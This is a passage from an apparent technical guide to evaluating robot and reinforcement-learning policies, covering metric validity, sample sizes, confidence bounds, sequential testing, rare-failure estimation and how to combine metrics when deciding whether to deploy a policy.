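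For repeated disturbances, the time until failure may be more useful. *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020) estimates how many footsteps a simulated legged robot takes before it falls. The method divides the robot's possible states into cells and records in a matrix how likely the robot is to pass from one cell to another in a footstep. A fall is a cell that the robot never leaves, so the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is 1. If the next largest, $\lambda_2$, is close to 1, the average number of footsteps before a fall is about

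$$\frac{1}{1 - \lambda_2}$$

Roughly, $\lambda_2$ is the chance of surviving one more footstep. A value of 0.999 gives about 1,000 footsteps.

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that involve time, such as "always stay within 0.5 metres of the centre" or "reach the target within 10 seconds". It converts each requirement into a margin that is positive if the recording meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For these two examples, with "reach" meaning to come within 0.1 metres, the margins are

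$$\rho_{\text{always}} = \min_t\left(0.5 - |x_t|\right), \qquad \rho_{\text{reach}} = \max_{t \le 10}\left(0.1 - |x_t - x^*|\right)$$

Earlier we compared two carts with the same return of 990. One stayed at 0.1 metres, and the other briefly strayed to 1.0 metres. Their margins for the "always" requirement are 0.4 and −0.5 metres, respectively.

A margin shows near misses, since a cart that reaches 0.49 metres when the limit is 0.5 has a margin of only 0.01. When several requirements must all hold, the evaluator takes the smallest of their margins. Margins in metres and degrees need a common scale first, and the choice of scale can determine which one is smallest. The margin depends only on the worst moment of a run, so a run with a hundred equally close near misses scores the same as a run with one.

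### Does the metric predict an outcome that matters?

A metric can be correctly defined and still be unhelpful. Before relying on one, the evaluator should check whether it predicts an outcome that matters, whether it provides information that the other metrics don't, and whether a useless policy can score well on it.

An evaluator can test whether a metric predicts failure by calculating it in one set of episodes and checking whether policies with worse values fail more often in another. Smoothness might predict falls, based on a robot experiment by Kobayashi and Yamanaka. They trained one policy with L2C2-v2, a method that discourages large changes in action between similar states. In ten trials on the real robot, it tracked commands about as well as the ordinary policy while using less torque and energy. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the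 ordinary policy fell and the smoother one did not. This second test was a video demonstration with two policies, so it does not establish how well smoothness predicts falls in general.

Smoother motion can also reduce task performance. On the simulated Ant, whose task is to move fast, stronger smoothing lowered the return. Evaluators should therefore require smooth motion only when jerky motion poses a hazard, such as gearbox wear.

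*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026), the most detailed check of smoothness metrics, audits metrics that developers use to select recorded demonstrations as training data for robots to imitate. One of them, spectral arc length, measures the length of the curve formed by the frequency spectrum of the gripper's speed. Hesitant movement contains many frequencies, so it should give a longer curve.

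Bassi used demonstrations by six people whom the dataset's creators had graded as better, okay or worse operators. The two tasks were moving a can and an insertion task called Square, and each had 200 demonstrations from better and worse operators combined. The score in the table is the chance that a metric ranks a random demonstration by a better operator above a random one by a worse operator. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row instead compares successful and failed demonstrations by a machine.

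| Demonstrations | Spectral arc length | Jerk | Episode length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, all lengths | 0.952 | 0.584 | 0.957 |
| Can, 140 to 175 steps | 0.628 | 0.896 | 0.485 |
| Square, all lengths | 0.898 | 0.431 | 0.936 |
| Square, 200 to 240 steps | 0.480 | 0.896 | 0.407 |
| Can, machine-made, all 150 steps | 0.454 | 0.706 | 0.500 |

Demonstration length identified operator skill slightly better than spectral arc length, which had seemed excellent. Worse operators took an average of 304 steps to move the can, and better operators took 143. In Bassi's implementation of spectral arc length, a longer recording has more frequency components, and noise in each one lengthens the curve. Among demonstrations of similar length, the metric lost most of its advantage, while simple jerk became a good indicator of skill. The individual scores are uncertain because these groups included only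 7 worse demonstrations for the can and 13 for Square, but the same pattern appeared in both tasks.

Telling skilled from unskilled operators is also different from telling success from failure. The machine-made set contained 3,900 demonstrations, all 150 steps long, of which 18.4 per cent succeeded. Spectral arc length did not help identify the successes. Another published metric, trajectory-envelope distance, measures how far a movement departs from a smoothed copy of itself. It scored 0.376, so failed demonstrations usually looked better than successful ones. Bassi's explanation, illustrated with one pair of recordings, is that a successful grasp required a large movement, whereas the failed gripper hovered in one place, opening and closing repeatedly.

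Bassi then trained policies on the half of the machine-made demonstrations that each metric rated best. Policies trained on the half selected by trajectory-envelope distance succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for a random half. The usefulness of selecting by jerk depended on the type of policy. It made no clear difference for one type but raised success from 11.6 to 21.2 per cent for a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones.

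The audit did not score policies under test, but the problem with episode length applies to their recordings too. An evaluator can check for it by replaying one recording at half speed. Bassi did this with a synthetic movement, and the slow copy scored worse on spectral arc length than a faster movement with an extra correction. If a metric changes greatly, the evaluator should compare only episodes of similar length or use another metric. Implementations of the same metric differ, so the evaluator should check each one.

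### Does it add information?

RoboEval shows what additional metrics can reveal and how much they overlap. The benchmark has eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including lifting a tray, packing a box and turning a valve. Wang and colleagues varied the positions and angles of the objects and tested six policies. Two of them, ACT and Diffusion Policy, were small networks trained separately for each task. The other four were larger pretrained models: GR00T N1.6, X-VLA and two versions of π0.5, one fully retrained for the tasks and one with only a small set of added weights.

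The thirteen metrics besides success covered progress through the stages, time, path length, jerk, collisions, slips and coordination between the arms. The most successful policy on each task led in only 34 of the 104 comparisons on these metrics. With six policies, it would have led in about 17 if the metrics were unrelated to success, so success and the other metrics are loosely related.

When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54 per cent of episodes and ACT in 48 per cent, a difference well within the uncertainty. But ACT's jerk was 6.8 m/s³, compared with 27.6 m/s³ for π0.5, and its gripper path was 1.7 metres long, compared with 4.6 metres. When stacking blocks, GR00T and Diffusion Policy both succeeded in about 5 per cent of episodes, but GR00T's arms collided with each other or with other parts of the robot 23.6 times per episode, compared with 2.0 times for Diffusion Policy.

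Stage progress gave useful information about policies that never succeeded. Three policies scored zero on lifting the tray, yet their average progress ranged from 35 to 47 per cent. In the box task, GR00T made no measurable progress in 66 per cent of episodes, so its developers would need to look at the first grasp.

However, some of the thirteen metrics overlap. The rankings by the three path-length metrics had correlations of at least 0.95, and those by the two jerk metrics had a correlation of 0.96. An evaluator could keep one metric of each type and lose very little information. Completion time had a correlation of about −0.6 with success, partly because failed episodes often run until the time limit.

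Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly each metric separated the six policies, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Success rate separated them most in every condition, followed by stage progress and the number of collisions between parts of the robot. RoboEval therefore gives no reason to drop the success rate in favour of more detailed metrics.

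But the coefficient depends on whether the evaluator reports success rates or failure rates. In the cube handover task, the six success rates were 8, 6, 0, 40, 10 and 0 per cent, which gives a coefficient of about 1.3. The corresponding failure rates contain the same information, but their coefficient is only about 0.15 because their mean is much larger.

A metric also isn't valid just because it varies between policies, since it can vary without predicting anything about a collision. To establish validity, Wang and colleagues would have to show that a metric's value in simulation predicts something like damage or injury on real robots, which RoboEval does not test.

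### Can a useless policy score well?

A policy that never moves has zero jerk, zero action change and zero mechanical work, and it usually avoids collisions, so it can score well on these metrics without doing the task. An evaluator can find metrics with this weakness by running every metric on a few deliberately bad policies, such as ones that do nothing, act at random or end the episode immediately. If a bad policy scores well on a metric, that metric needs a success requirement alongside it.

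*Active Predicting Coding* (2022) includes this warning with its own metric, relative stability, which measures how far an agent's recent results fall below its best recent result:

$$RS = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{W_i - \max(W)}{\max(W)}\right|$$

Here $W_i$ is the result of episode $i$, $K$ is 100, and a lower value is better. An agent that earns 1 point out of a possible 100 in every episode gets a perfect score of zero, so the paper recommends also reporting average return.

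RoboEval's results contain a similar problem, because policies that often failed still had low jerk. When lifting a pot, X-VLA never succeeded, yet its jerk was 36.4 metres per second cubed, compared with 62.6 in successful human demonstrations. ACT had the lowest jerk of the six policies on every task. When stacking blocks, it succeeded in only 18 per cent of episodes, and its gripper moved 0.58 metres in an average of 877 steps. People covered 0.42 metres in 84 steps, so ACT moved about an eighth as far per step. Wang and colleagues attribute the policies' low jerk to how learned policies generate actions, but slow or stalled movement probably explains part of ACT's result.

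Mai and colleagues measured this effect directly. They defined a low-motion failure as a failed episode in which the average action change per step is below a threshold. On RoboTwin2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, they tested π0.5 and two policies trained to predict how the scene will change, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. Action change and jerk are measured on the commanded joint positions.

| | π0.5 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
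|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 44.3% | 67.3% | 81.6% |
| Action change, successes | 0.0576 | 0.0600 | 0.0295 |
| Action change, failures | 0.0336 | 0.0312 | 0.0346 |
| Jerk, successes | 0.0237 | 0.0339 | 0.0311 |
| Jerk, failures | 0.0211 | 0.0375 | 0.0599 |
| Failures with low motion | 95.3% | 99.8% | 32.9% |

π0.5 and FastWAM looked much smoother by action change when they failed than when they succeeded. Mai and colleagues conclude that smoothness metrics are most useful when policies have high or similar success rates.

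The researchers attribute π0.5's low average jerk to failures in which it stalled, but the table shows that it also had the lowest jerk in successful episodes. The arms may also still have been moving in episodes labelled "low motion". About 25 per cent of each policy's successful episodes fell below the threshold for that label, which suggests that the researchers set it at the 25th percentile of each policy's own successes. In π0.5's failures, the average action change was still 58 per cent of its value in successes.

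Failed movement can also be rough. LingBot-VA's jerk was almost twice as high in failures as in successes, and Bassi's failed demonstrations had a higher average jerk than the successful ones (112.8 against 85.7). An evaluator who corrects for failures therefore cannot assume that they always make a policy look smoother.

Comparing smoothness only on successful episodes excludes stalled ones but creates a different bias, because a weak policy may succeed only on easy tasks. The evaluator can reduce this bias by comparing smoothness on the starting states from which both policies succeeded, and reporting how many there were.

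### A stability score with weak evidence

*ARCUS-H* (2026) is a software tool that calculates a single stability score for trained policies under stress. Its developers claim that return is a poor guide to how a policy behaves when conditions worsen. The published evidence for this claim has several problems, which weaken what would otherwise be a strong argument for additional metrics.

A forum post about the *ARCUS-H* project describes 979,200 test episodes with 51 policy configurations. According to its heading, reward explains 3.7 per cent of the variation in stability, but the text below gives a correlation of 0.240 and an $R^2$ of 0.057, or 5.7 per cent. For a simple correlation, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation, so these two figures are consistent apart from rounding. A share of 3.7 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.19, and the post does not explain the difference.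 Both shares describe a weak relationship, but the discrepancy suggests that nobody checked the headline result carefully.

The correlation may also be more uncertain than the post states. It is based on 255 observations of 51 policy configurations, and observations of the same configuration are unlikely to be independent. With 51 independent observations, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.48.

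The March 2026 preprint reports a correlation of 0.14 (p = 0.364) between return and the rate of "collapse" when the reward is inverted, and presents this as confirmation that return does not capture fragility. But a high p-value only means that the data are compatible with no relationship. The correlation and p-value imply about 45 observations and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.42, so the data are also compatible with a moderate relationship.

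Inverting the reward is also a strange test for a policy that has finished training. Like the false rewards in *Robust Gymnasium*, an inverted reward cannot change what a frozen policy does unless the policy receives the reward as an input. Otherwise, any collapse in the score would come from calculating it with the altered reward.

The composite score, which combines components named competence, coherence, continuity, integrity and meaning, may also overlap with return. If competence is calculated from reward or task success, the score partly includes return. This would tend to strengthen the correlation between the two, so it cannot explain why the reported correlation is weak, but it would make the composite hard to interpret. An evaluator would need to correlate return with each component separately.

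The definition of collapse can also penalise consistent policies, because the tool sets the threshold for each run from the policy's own scores before the stress begins. Suppose the threshold is the 5th percentile of those scores, and the scores are normally distributed. A steady policy with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would collapse below about 0.88, while an erratic policy with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would collapse only below about 0.45. If stress lowered their scores to 0.87 and 0.50, the tool would count only the steady policy as collapsed, even though it still scored higher.

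The main comparison is between return without stress and stability under stress. A weak correlation between them could mean only that policies need to be tested under stress, which a robustness curve of return already does. To show that the new score adds information, the developers would have to compare it with return under the same stress.

The forum post reports that observation noise made SAC policies collapse in 92.5 per cent of cases and TD3 policies in 61.0 per cent. The post attributes this difference to SAC's bias toward varied actions, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. An evaluator choosing between two such policies could repeat the test with a simpler measure by adding the same sensor noise to both, in physical units, and counting how often each one fails.

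## How many episodes a comparison needs

A count of failures means little without enough episodes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' two energy-bar policies succeeded in 13 of 20 and 14 of 20 runs. If the true success rates were 65 and 70 per cent, an evaluator would need about 1,370 runs of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference, how much results vary, and what the evaluator wants to claim.

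### What to repeat

Results vary between episodes, perturbation draws, and training runs. The evaluator has to repeat whichever of these the claim is about.

| Claim | What the evaluator repeats |
|---|---|
| This policy fails less often than that one in this test | Episodes |
| This policy tolerates miscalibrated sensors | Sensor offsets, each drawn afresh |
| This algorithm produces better policies than that one | Training runs with different seeds |

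Extra episodes cannot make up for too few training seeds. Suppose the true average returns of an algorithm's policies have a standard deviation of 40 from seed to seed, and each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 50 from episode to episode. For $K$ seeds with $n$ episodes each, the standard error, which is the typical error of the overall average, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{40^2}{K} + \frac{50^2}{K n}}$$

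The standard error is 40.0 with one seed and 10,000 episodes, but 9.6 with 20 seeds and 10 episodes each, which is a fiftieth as many episodes in total.

The same reasoning applies to a perturbation that stays constant within an episode. An evaluator who draws five sensor offsets and runs 200 episodes with each has 1,000 episodes but has tested only five miscalibrated sensors. In simulation, the evaluator can just as easily draw a new offset for every episode and test 1,000 of them.

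### Detecting a difference in return

Before the test, the evaluator chooses the smallest difference $\Delta$ that matters and two error rates. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, in either direction, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$. If both policies' returns have standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of episodes per policy is about

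$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a standard deviation of 50 and a difference of 5, this gives about 1,570 episodes per policy. Halving the difference quadruples the number of episodes needed. With only 25 episodes per policy, the true difference must be about 40 for the evaluator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

The calculation for failure rates is similar, with $p(1-p)$ in place of each policy's variance, where $p$ is that policy's failure rate. Distinguishing a policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes from one that fails in 2 per cent takes about 2,300 episodes per policy.

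### Sharing the random draws

The evaluator can often reduce these numbers by running both policies from the same starting states with the same noise, then analysing the difference in return within each pair. If a difficult start lowers both returns, its effect largely cancels in the difference. If the paired returns have correlation $\rho$, the number of pairs required is $(1-\rho)$ times the number of episodes per policy required with independent runs.

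| Correlation | Pairs needed for $\Delta = 5$, $\sigma = 50$ |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 785 |
| 0 | 1,570 |
| −0.2 | 1,884 |

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. Pairing made the 95 per cent interval for the change in output per person ten times narrower. The seeds in that study also controlled training, so the correlations may be different for episodes of two frozen controllers.

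Reusing a seed does not guarantee that both policies receive the same noise. A simulator usually takes random numbers from a single sequence, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. Suppose a simulated gripper uses one random number each time an object slips. If the object slips once more under one policy, every later sensor reading gets different noise from the matching reading in the other policy's run. Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random value from the seed and a label for the event, which for a robot could be the sensor's name and the time step.

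Even with perfectly matched noise, pairing should help less when the two policies' trajectories diverge, because the same noise may affect one robot at a difficult moment while the other is somewhere else. This is an inference for learned controllers, and the closest test is in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), which simulated births and maternal deaths with and without a preventive treatment. Paired results were more strongly correlated when the treatment reached 10 per cent of people than when it reached 90 per cent, which changed the simulation more.

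A pilot test of perhaps 50 pairs gives an estimate of $s_d$, the standard deviation of the differences in return. The full test then needs about $7.85\, s_d^2/\Delta^2$ pairs. For a difference between two averages, the paired runs are also enough to show how much sharing draws helped. Sharing draws does not change either policy's own variance, so the evaluator can compare the variance of the differences with the sum of the two separate variances. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats a textbook warning that only rerunning a simulation without shared draws will show how much they helped, but that rerun is unnecessary here.

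*Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026) points out that pairing has no such benefit when the evaluator tests each policy against a fixed requirement. This is because the test never subtracts one policy's result from another's.

### Bounding a failure rate

For a fixed requirement such as "fails in fewer than 5 per cent of episodes", the evaluator needs an upper bound on the true failure rate. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the rate at which so few failures would be surprising. With $k$ failures in $N$ independent episodes, the upper bound $p_{\max}$ at confidence $1-\delta$ satisfies

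$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,p_{\max}^{\,j}\,(1-p_{\max})^{N-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate is $p_{\max}$. With no failures it reduces to $(1-p_{\max})^N = \delta$, so the number of episodes needed to support a limit of $p^*$ is

$$N = \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p^*)}$$

rounded up. Forty-five episodes without a failure support "below 5 per cent" at 90 per cent confidence. Supporting "below 0.1 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995. The confidence level describes the procedure: if a policy's true failure rate is 5 per cent or more, it has at most a 10 per cent chance of passing the 45-episode test.

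Each failure raises the number needed. GS and colleagues calculated it for a limit of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

| Failures | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

A policy with a true failure rate of 4 per cent needs well over a thousand episodes to pass reliably, while one with a rate near zero may pass with 45.

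The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the number of episodes in advance. It does not hold if the evaluator starts with 45 episodes, continues to 77 if one of them fails, and goes on down the table, which is roughly what GS and colleagues recommend when a pass still looks feasible. A policy that fails in exactly 5 per cent of episodes has a 10 per cent chance of passing at 45. If the evaluator also checks at 77, 105 and 132 episodes, the policy's chance of passing at one of the four checks rises to about 20 per cent. An evaluator who wants to extend a test needs a method designed for it.

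### Bounding an average

Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee for average return, provided every return lies between known limits $a$ and $b$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true average is at least

$$\bar R - (b - a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the $N$ observed returns. The formula depends on the range of possible returns and ignores how much they actually varied. On GS and colleagues' task of reaching a goal, a policy with an average return of about 22 over 10,000 episodes had a lower bound of about −278. A gap of 300 implies a range of 20,000. Reducing it to 5 would take about 36 million episodes. On another of their tasks, the same gap of 300 was tolerable because the average return was 2,881.

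A narrower range helps only if the returns cannot fall outside it. An evaluator can instead choose a minimum acceptable return in advance, such as 15, and use the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the share of episodes that fall below it. This bound does not depend on the range.

The bootstrap needs no limits on the returns. The evaluator draws $N$ returns at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded ones, averages them, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of those averages form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. The procedure also works for other metrics, including the area under a robustness curve. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for most comparisons, but note that it usually needs more data to give a narrow interval than a method based on Student's t-distribution, which suits averages whose errors are close to normal.

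The bootstrap cannot account for failures that are absent from the recorded episodes. After 45 episodes without a failure, every resample also has none, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound from the same data is 5 per cent.

### Trimmed averages and the worst episodes

Much of the standard advice on uncertainty in reinforcement learning concerns training algorithms. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and then drew smaller samples from the results. Published comparisons on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs, and some of their conclusions looked doubtful. For example, one algorithm may have been better than another with a higher published score. A reliable median score needed closer to 50 or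 100 runs.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed bootstrap intervals that resample the runs separately within each game. These worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less between repeated experiments than the median does, and a few games with very high scores cannot dominate it the way they can dominate the ordinary mean.

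The interquartile mean is unsuitable for summarising a single policy's episodes when safety matters. A policy that earns 1,000 in 80 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest has an ordinary mean of 800 but an interquartile mean of 1,000, because trimming the lowest quarter of episodes removes every failure. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, each score was already an average over 100 episodes, so the trimming dropped weak training runs and difficult games rather than individual failed episodes.

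Chan and colleagues had earlier used a metric for the bad tail, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of the results:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\right]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the return below which a share $\alpha$ of episodes fall. For the policy that earns 1,000 in 95 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, the CVaR at 5 per cent is 0, compared with 950 for the policy that always earns 950. Chan and colleagues use it alongside the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles and is zero for both policies.

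CVaR needs many episodes because it averages only the worst of them. At the 5 per cent level, a test of 100 episodes supplies just five values. The metric is still used; *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies it to repeated episodes of trained policies. Hugging Face's software version, *RL Reliability*, leaves out the permutation tests and bootstrap intervals that Chan and colleagues supplied for comparing algorithms, so users have to calculate the uncertainty themselves.

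This advice also includes little about perturbations. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* notes that earlier recommendations did not assume that observations at test time would differ from those in training. The formulas still apply to a perturbed test, but the evaluator has to treat each perturbation size as a separate condition.

### Several conditions and whole curves

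The chance of at least one wrong conclusion grows with the number of conditions. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the conditions. For nine conditions and an overall confidence of 90 per cent, $\delta$ falls from 0.1 to 0.1/9 in each. The number of failure-free episodes needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent then rises from 45 to 88 per condition, or 792 in total.

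The correction also applies to a robustness curve. Agarwal and colleagues' plots of score distributions have pointwise 95 per cent bands, so each point has its own interval. If a curve has 20 independent points, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A simultaneous band contains the whole true curve with the stated probability. The Bonferroni correction produces a 95 per cent simultaneous band by raising the confidence of each of the 20 intervals to 99.75 per cent, which makes them about 1.5 times as wide.

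Bonferroni bands remain valid but become wider than necessary when the points share starting states and noise, because their errors tend to be correlated. The evaluator can instead resample whole episodes, keeping together each starting state's results at every perturbation size. For each resample, the evaluator finds the largest deviation from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the width of the band.

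A pointwise interval is enough for a perturbation size chosen before the test, such as the noise level on a data sheet. The evaluator needs a simultaneous band if they look at the curve first and then pick out where it drops or crosses another curve.

Tolerance can be measured with fewer episodes. The evaluator tests the perturbation sizes in increasing order, each at the full 90 per cent confidence, and stops at the first that does not pass. The reported tolerance can be too high only if the policy wrongly passes at the first size where its true failure rate is too high, and the chance of this is at most 10 per cent. Testing several sizes therefore needs no correction, and 45 failure-free episodes per size are still enough. The evaluator must fix the order in advance and cannot skip a failed size to try a larger one.

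When an evaluator screens dozens of metrics for further study, the Bonferroni correction may be too strict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes false-discovery-rate control, which limits the expected share of wrong findings among those reported. Because this method allows some errors, it is better suited to choosing what to investigate than to approving a machine.

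### Stopping a robot test early

Each trial on a physical robot takes staff time, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed in simulation that this practice raises the error rate above the intended level, and developed STEP, a sequential test that keeps the rate within that level.

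STEP compares two policies by their successes and failures. The evaluator sets the error rate and a maximum number of trials in advance. For each trial number, STEP calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping, spreading the permitted error evenly over the trials. After each trial, the evaluator looks up the current counts and either stops or continues.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials of each before a decision |
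|---|---|---|
| Wiping up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 8 |
| Folding a towel, shorter and longer training | 56%, 92% | 19 |
| Carrot on plate, two sets of conditions | 59%, 68% | None after 100 |
| Carrot on plate, two policies | 68%, 76% | None after 100 |
| Aubergine in basket, simulated | 40%, 56% | 131 |
| Stacking a cube, simulated | 0%, 3% | 225 |

The simulated comparisons used an error limit of 1 per cent instead of 5. The comparison on the carrot tasks unsurprisingly reached no decision, since detecting a difference between 59 and 68 per cent takes about 450 trials of each policy by the standard formula. Many robot studies use 10 to 60 trials, so they can detect only large differences.

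The number of distinct starting arrangements matters as well as the number of trials. The spill and towel tests each had 50 trials per condition, but the spill test used ten starting arrangements and the towel test used five, each repeated several times. The results are therefore good evidence about those arrangements but weaker evidence about others.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) extended sequential testing to returns and partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. Their paper shares its main title, *Beyond Binary Success*, with Xu and colleagues' study of lighting changes, but it is a separate work. N-SCORE starts with an evidence score of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

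$$X_{n+1} = \left(1 + \xi_n\,(r_1 - r_0)\right) X_n$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $\xi_n$ is also between 0 and 1, and the method sets it before the results of that pair are known. If the new policy is no better, the evidence score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore stop when the score reaches 20 and declare the new policy better. With a weight of 0.5, this would take eight pairs if the new policy scored 1 and the old one 0 every time.

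On five simulated robot tasks with up to 2,000 trials in total, N-SCORE used 598 trials when scoring partial credit, while STEP used 1,280 when scoring only success. On five hardware tasks with up to 500 trials, N-SCORE used 286 and STEP used 376. However, partial credit measures how far a policy gets through a task, and a policy that gets further on average may still complete the task less often. An evaluator who needs the task completed therefore still has to count successes.

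N-SCORE also compared the returns of policies for simulated robots. Deciding between PPO and DDPG, an algorithm related to TD3, took 8 pairs on HalfCheetah and 267 on the inverted pendulum. On the inverted pendulum, 1,000 pairs were not enough to separate SAC and TD3, because both policies earned the maximum return every time. The method requires independent trials and known limits on the score.

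Passing such a test at a 5 per cent error rate does not make it 95 per cent likely that the new policy is better, although the N-SCORE paper words its theorem's guarantee that way. Suppose a team tests 100 changes to a policy, ten of them real improvements, and each test detects a real improvement 80 per cent of the time. On average, the team will accept eight real improvements and 4.5 useless changes, so 36 per cent of the changes it accepts will be useless.

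### Estimating rare failures

If a policy fails once in 30,000 episodes, direct testing is slow even in a simulator. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for this. The evaluator draws each disturbance $w$ from a harsher distribution $q$ in place of the realistic distribution $p$, and gives each failure the weight $p(w)/q(w)$:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{episode } i \text{ failed}\}\,\frac{p(w_i)}{q(w_i)}$$

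Suppose each episode has one gust of wind, whose force is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy fails whenever the force exceeds 4. The true failure rate is about 0.0032 per cent. Estimating it with a standard error of one tenth of its value would take about 3.2 million ordinary episodes. If the evaluator instead draws the gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, about half the episodes fail, and about 450 episodes are enough for the same precision.

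The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the policy also fails when the wind blows in the opposite direction with a force above 4, the shifted distribution will almost never produce such a gust. The estimate will probably be half the true rate, and its small error bar won't reveal the mistake. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can first search for different ways to make the policy fail, using methods like those for finding worst-case perturbations, and then sample around each one. Drawing a tenth of the episodes from the realistic distribution keeps every weight at 10 or below, which prevents a single unexpected failure from dominating the estimate.

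Importance sampling is also harder when the noise changes at every step, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights for all its steps. Shifting the noise by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 500 steps makes the weights so uneven that 1,000 episodes estimate an ordinary average about as precisely as seven unweighted ones. Importance sampling therefore works best when a few quantities, such as the load or the strongest gust, determine most failures.

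The estimate is also only as accurate as the realistic distribution. If the standard deviation of the gusts were 1.1 instead of 1, forces above 4 would be more than four times as common.

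## Deciding whether a policy may be deployed

The evaluator needs a rule that turns the results on several metrics into one decision about whether to approve a policy. Precise estimates of each metric aren't enough, because one policy may be faster than another and use less energy but collide more often.

### Three ways to combine metrics

Suppose a hospital has tested four policies for a delivery robot.

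| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Collisions per 1,000 deliveries | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Brisk | 26 | 4 | 22 |
| Clumsy | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Fast | 32 | 9 | 23 |

A weighted score multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results. The last column gives deliveries a weight of 1 and collisions a weight of −1. Fast leads, although it collides nine times as often as Careful, because its 12 extra deliveries per hour outweigh its 8 extra collisions. With a weight of −3 on collisions, Careful leads with 17 and Fast drops to 5. But if a stronger motor raised Fast's rate to 45 deliveries per hour with the same collision rate, Fast would score 18 and lead again. Whatever the weight on collisions, a large enough increase in the delivery rate can offset them.

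Some evaluators avoid choosing weights by scaling each metric from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best and adding the scaled values. The winner then depends on which other policies are compared. Among these four, Brisk wins with 1.13, ahead of Careful and Fast with 1.00 each. If the hospital adds a reckless policy with 33 deliveries and 41 collisions, the difference between 4 and 9 collisions shrinks on the new scale, and Fast wins with 1.72 against 1.39 for Brisk.

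Pareto comparison needs no weights. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and the evaluator discards every dominated policy. Brisk dominates Clumsy, but the other three remain. The reckless policy would also remain, because no other policy is as fast, so remaining in the comparison does not show that a policy is acceptable. The method also tends to eliminate fewer policies as metrics are added. If results on each metric were independent of results on the others, one of two policies would dominate the other half the time with two metrics, but only one time in 512 with ten.

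The third method sets a minimum requirement on each metric. If the hospital requires at least 15 deliveries per hour and at most 2 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, only Careful passes, and Fast would fail even if it were faster. This method has drawbacks too. It accepts a policy with 1.9 collisions and rejects one with 2.1, although the difference is small, and it may reject every candidate. A good policy can also fail by bad luck. If it has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 60 per cent of the time.

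If a policy must pass every test, the tests don't need a Bonferroni correction. A policy that violates a requirement can be approved only if it wrongly passes the test for that requirement, and at 90 per cent confidence the chance of this is at most 10 per cent.

The three methods work best in sequence. The evaluator first sets minimum requirements for every hazard and for basic usefulness, then discards the dominated policies among those that pass, and finally uses weights only for quantities that the owner is willing to trade against each other, such as energy and time.

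### Fixing the requirements before the test

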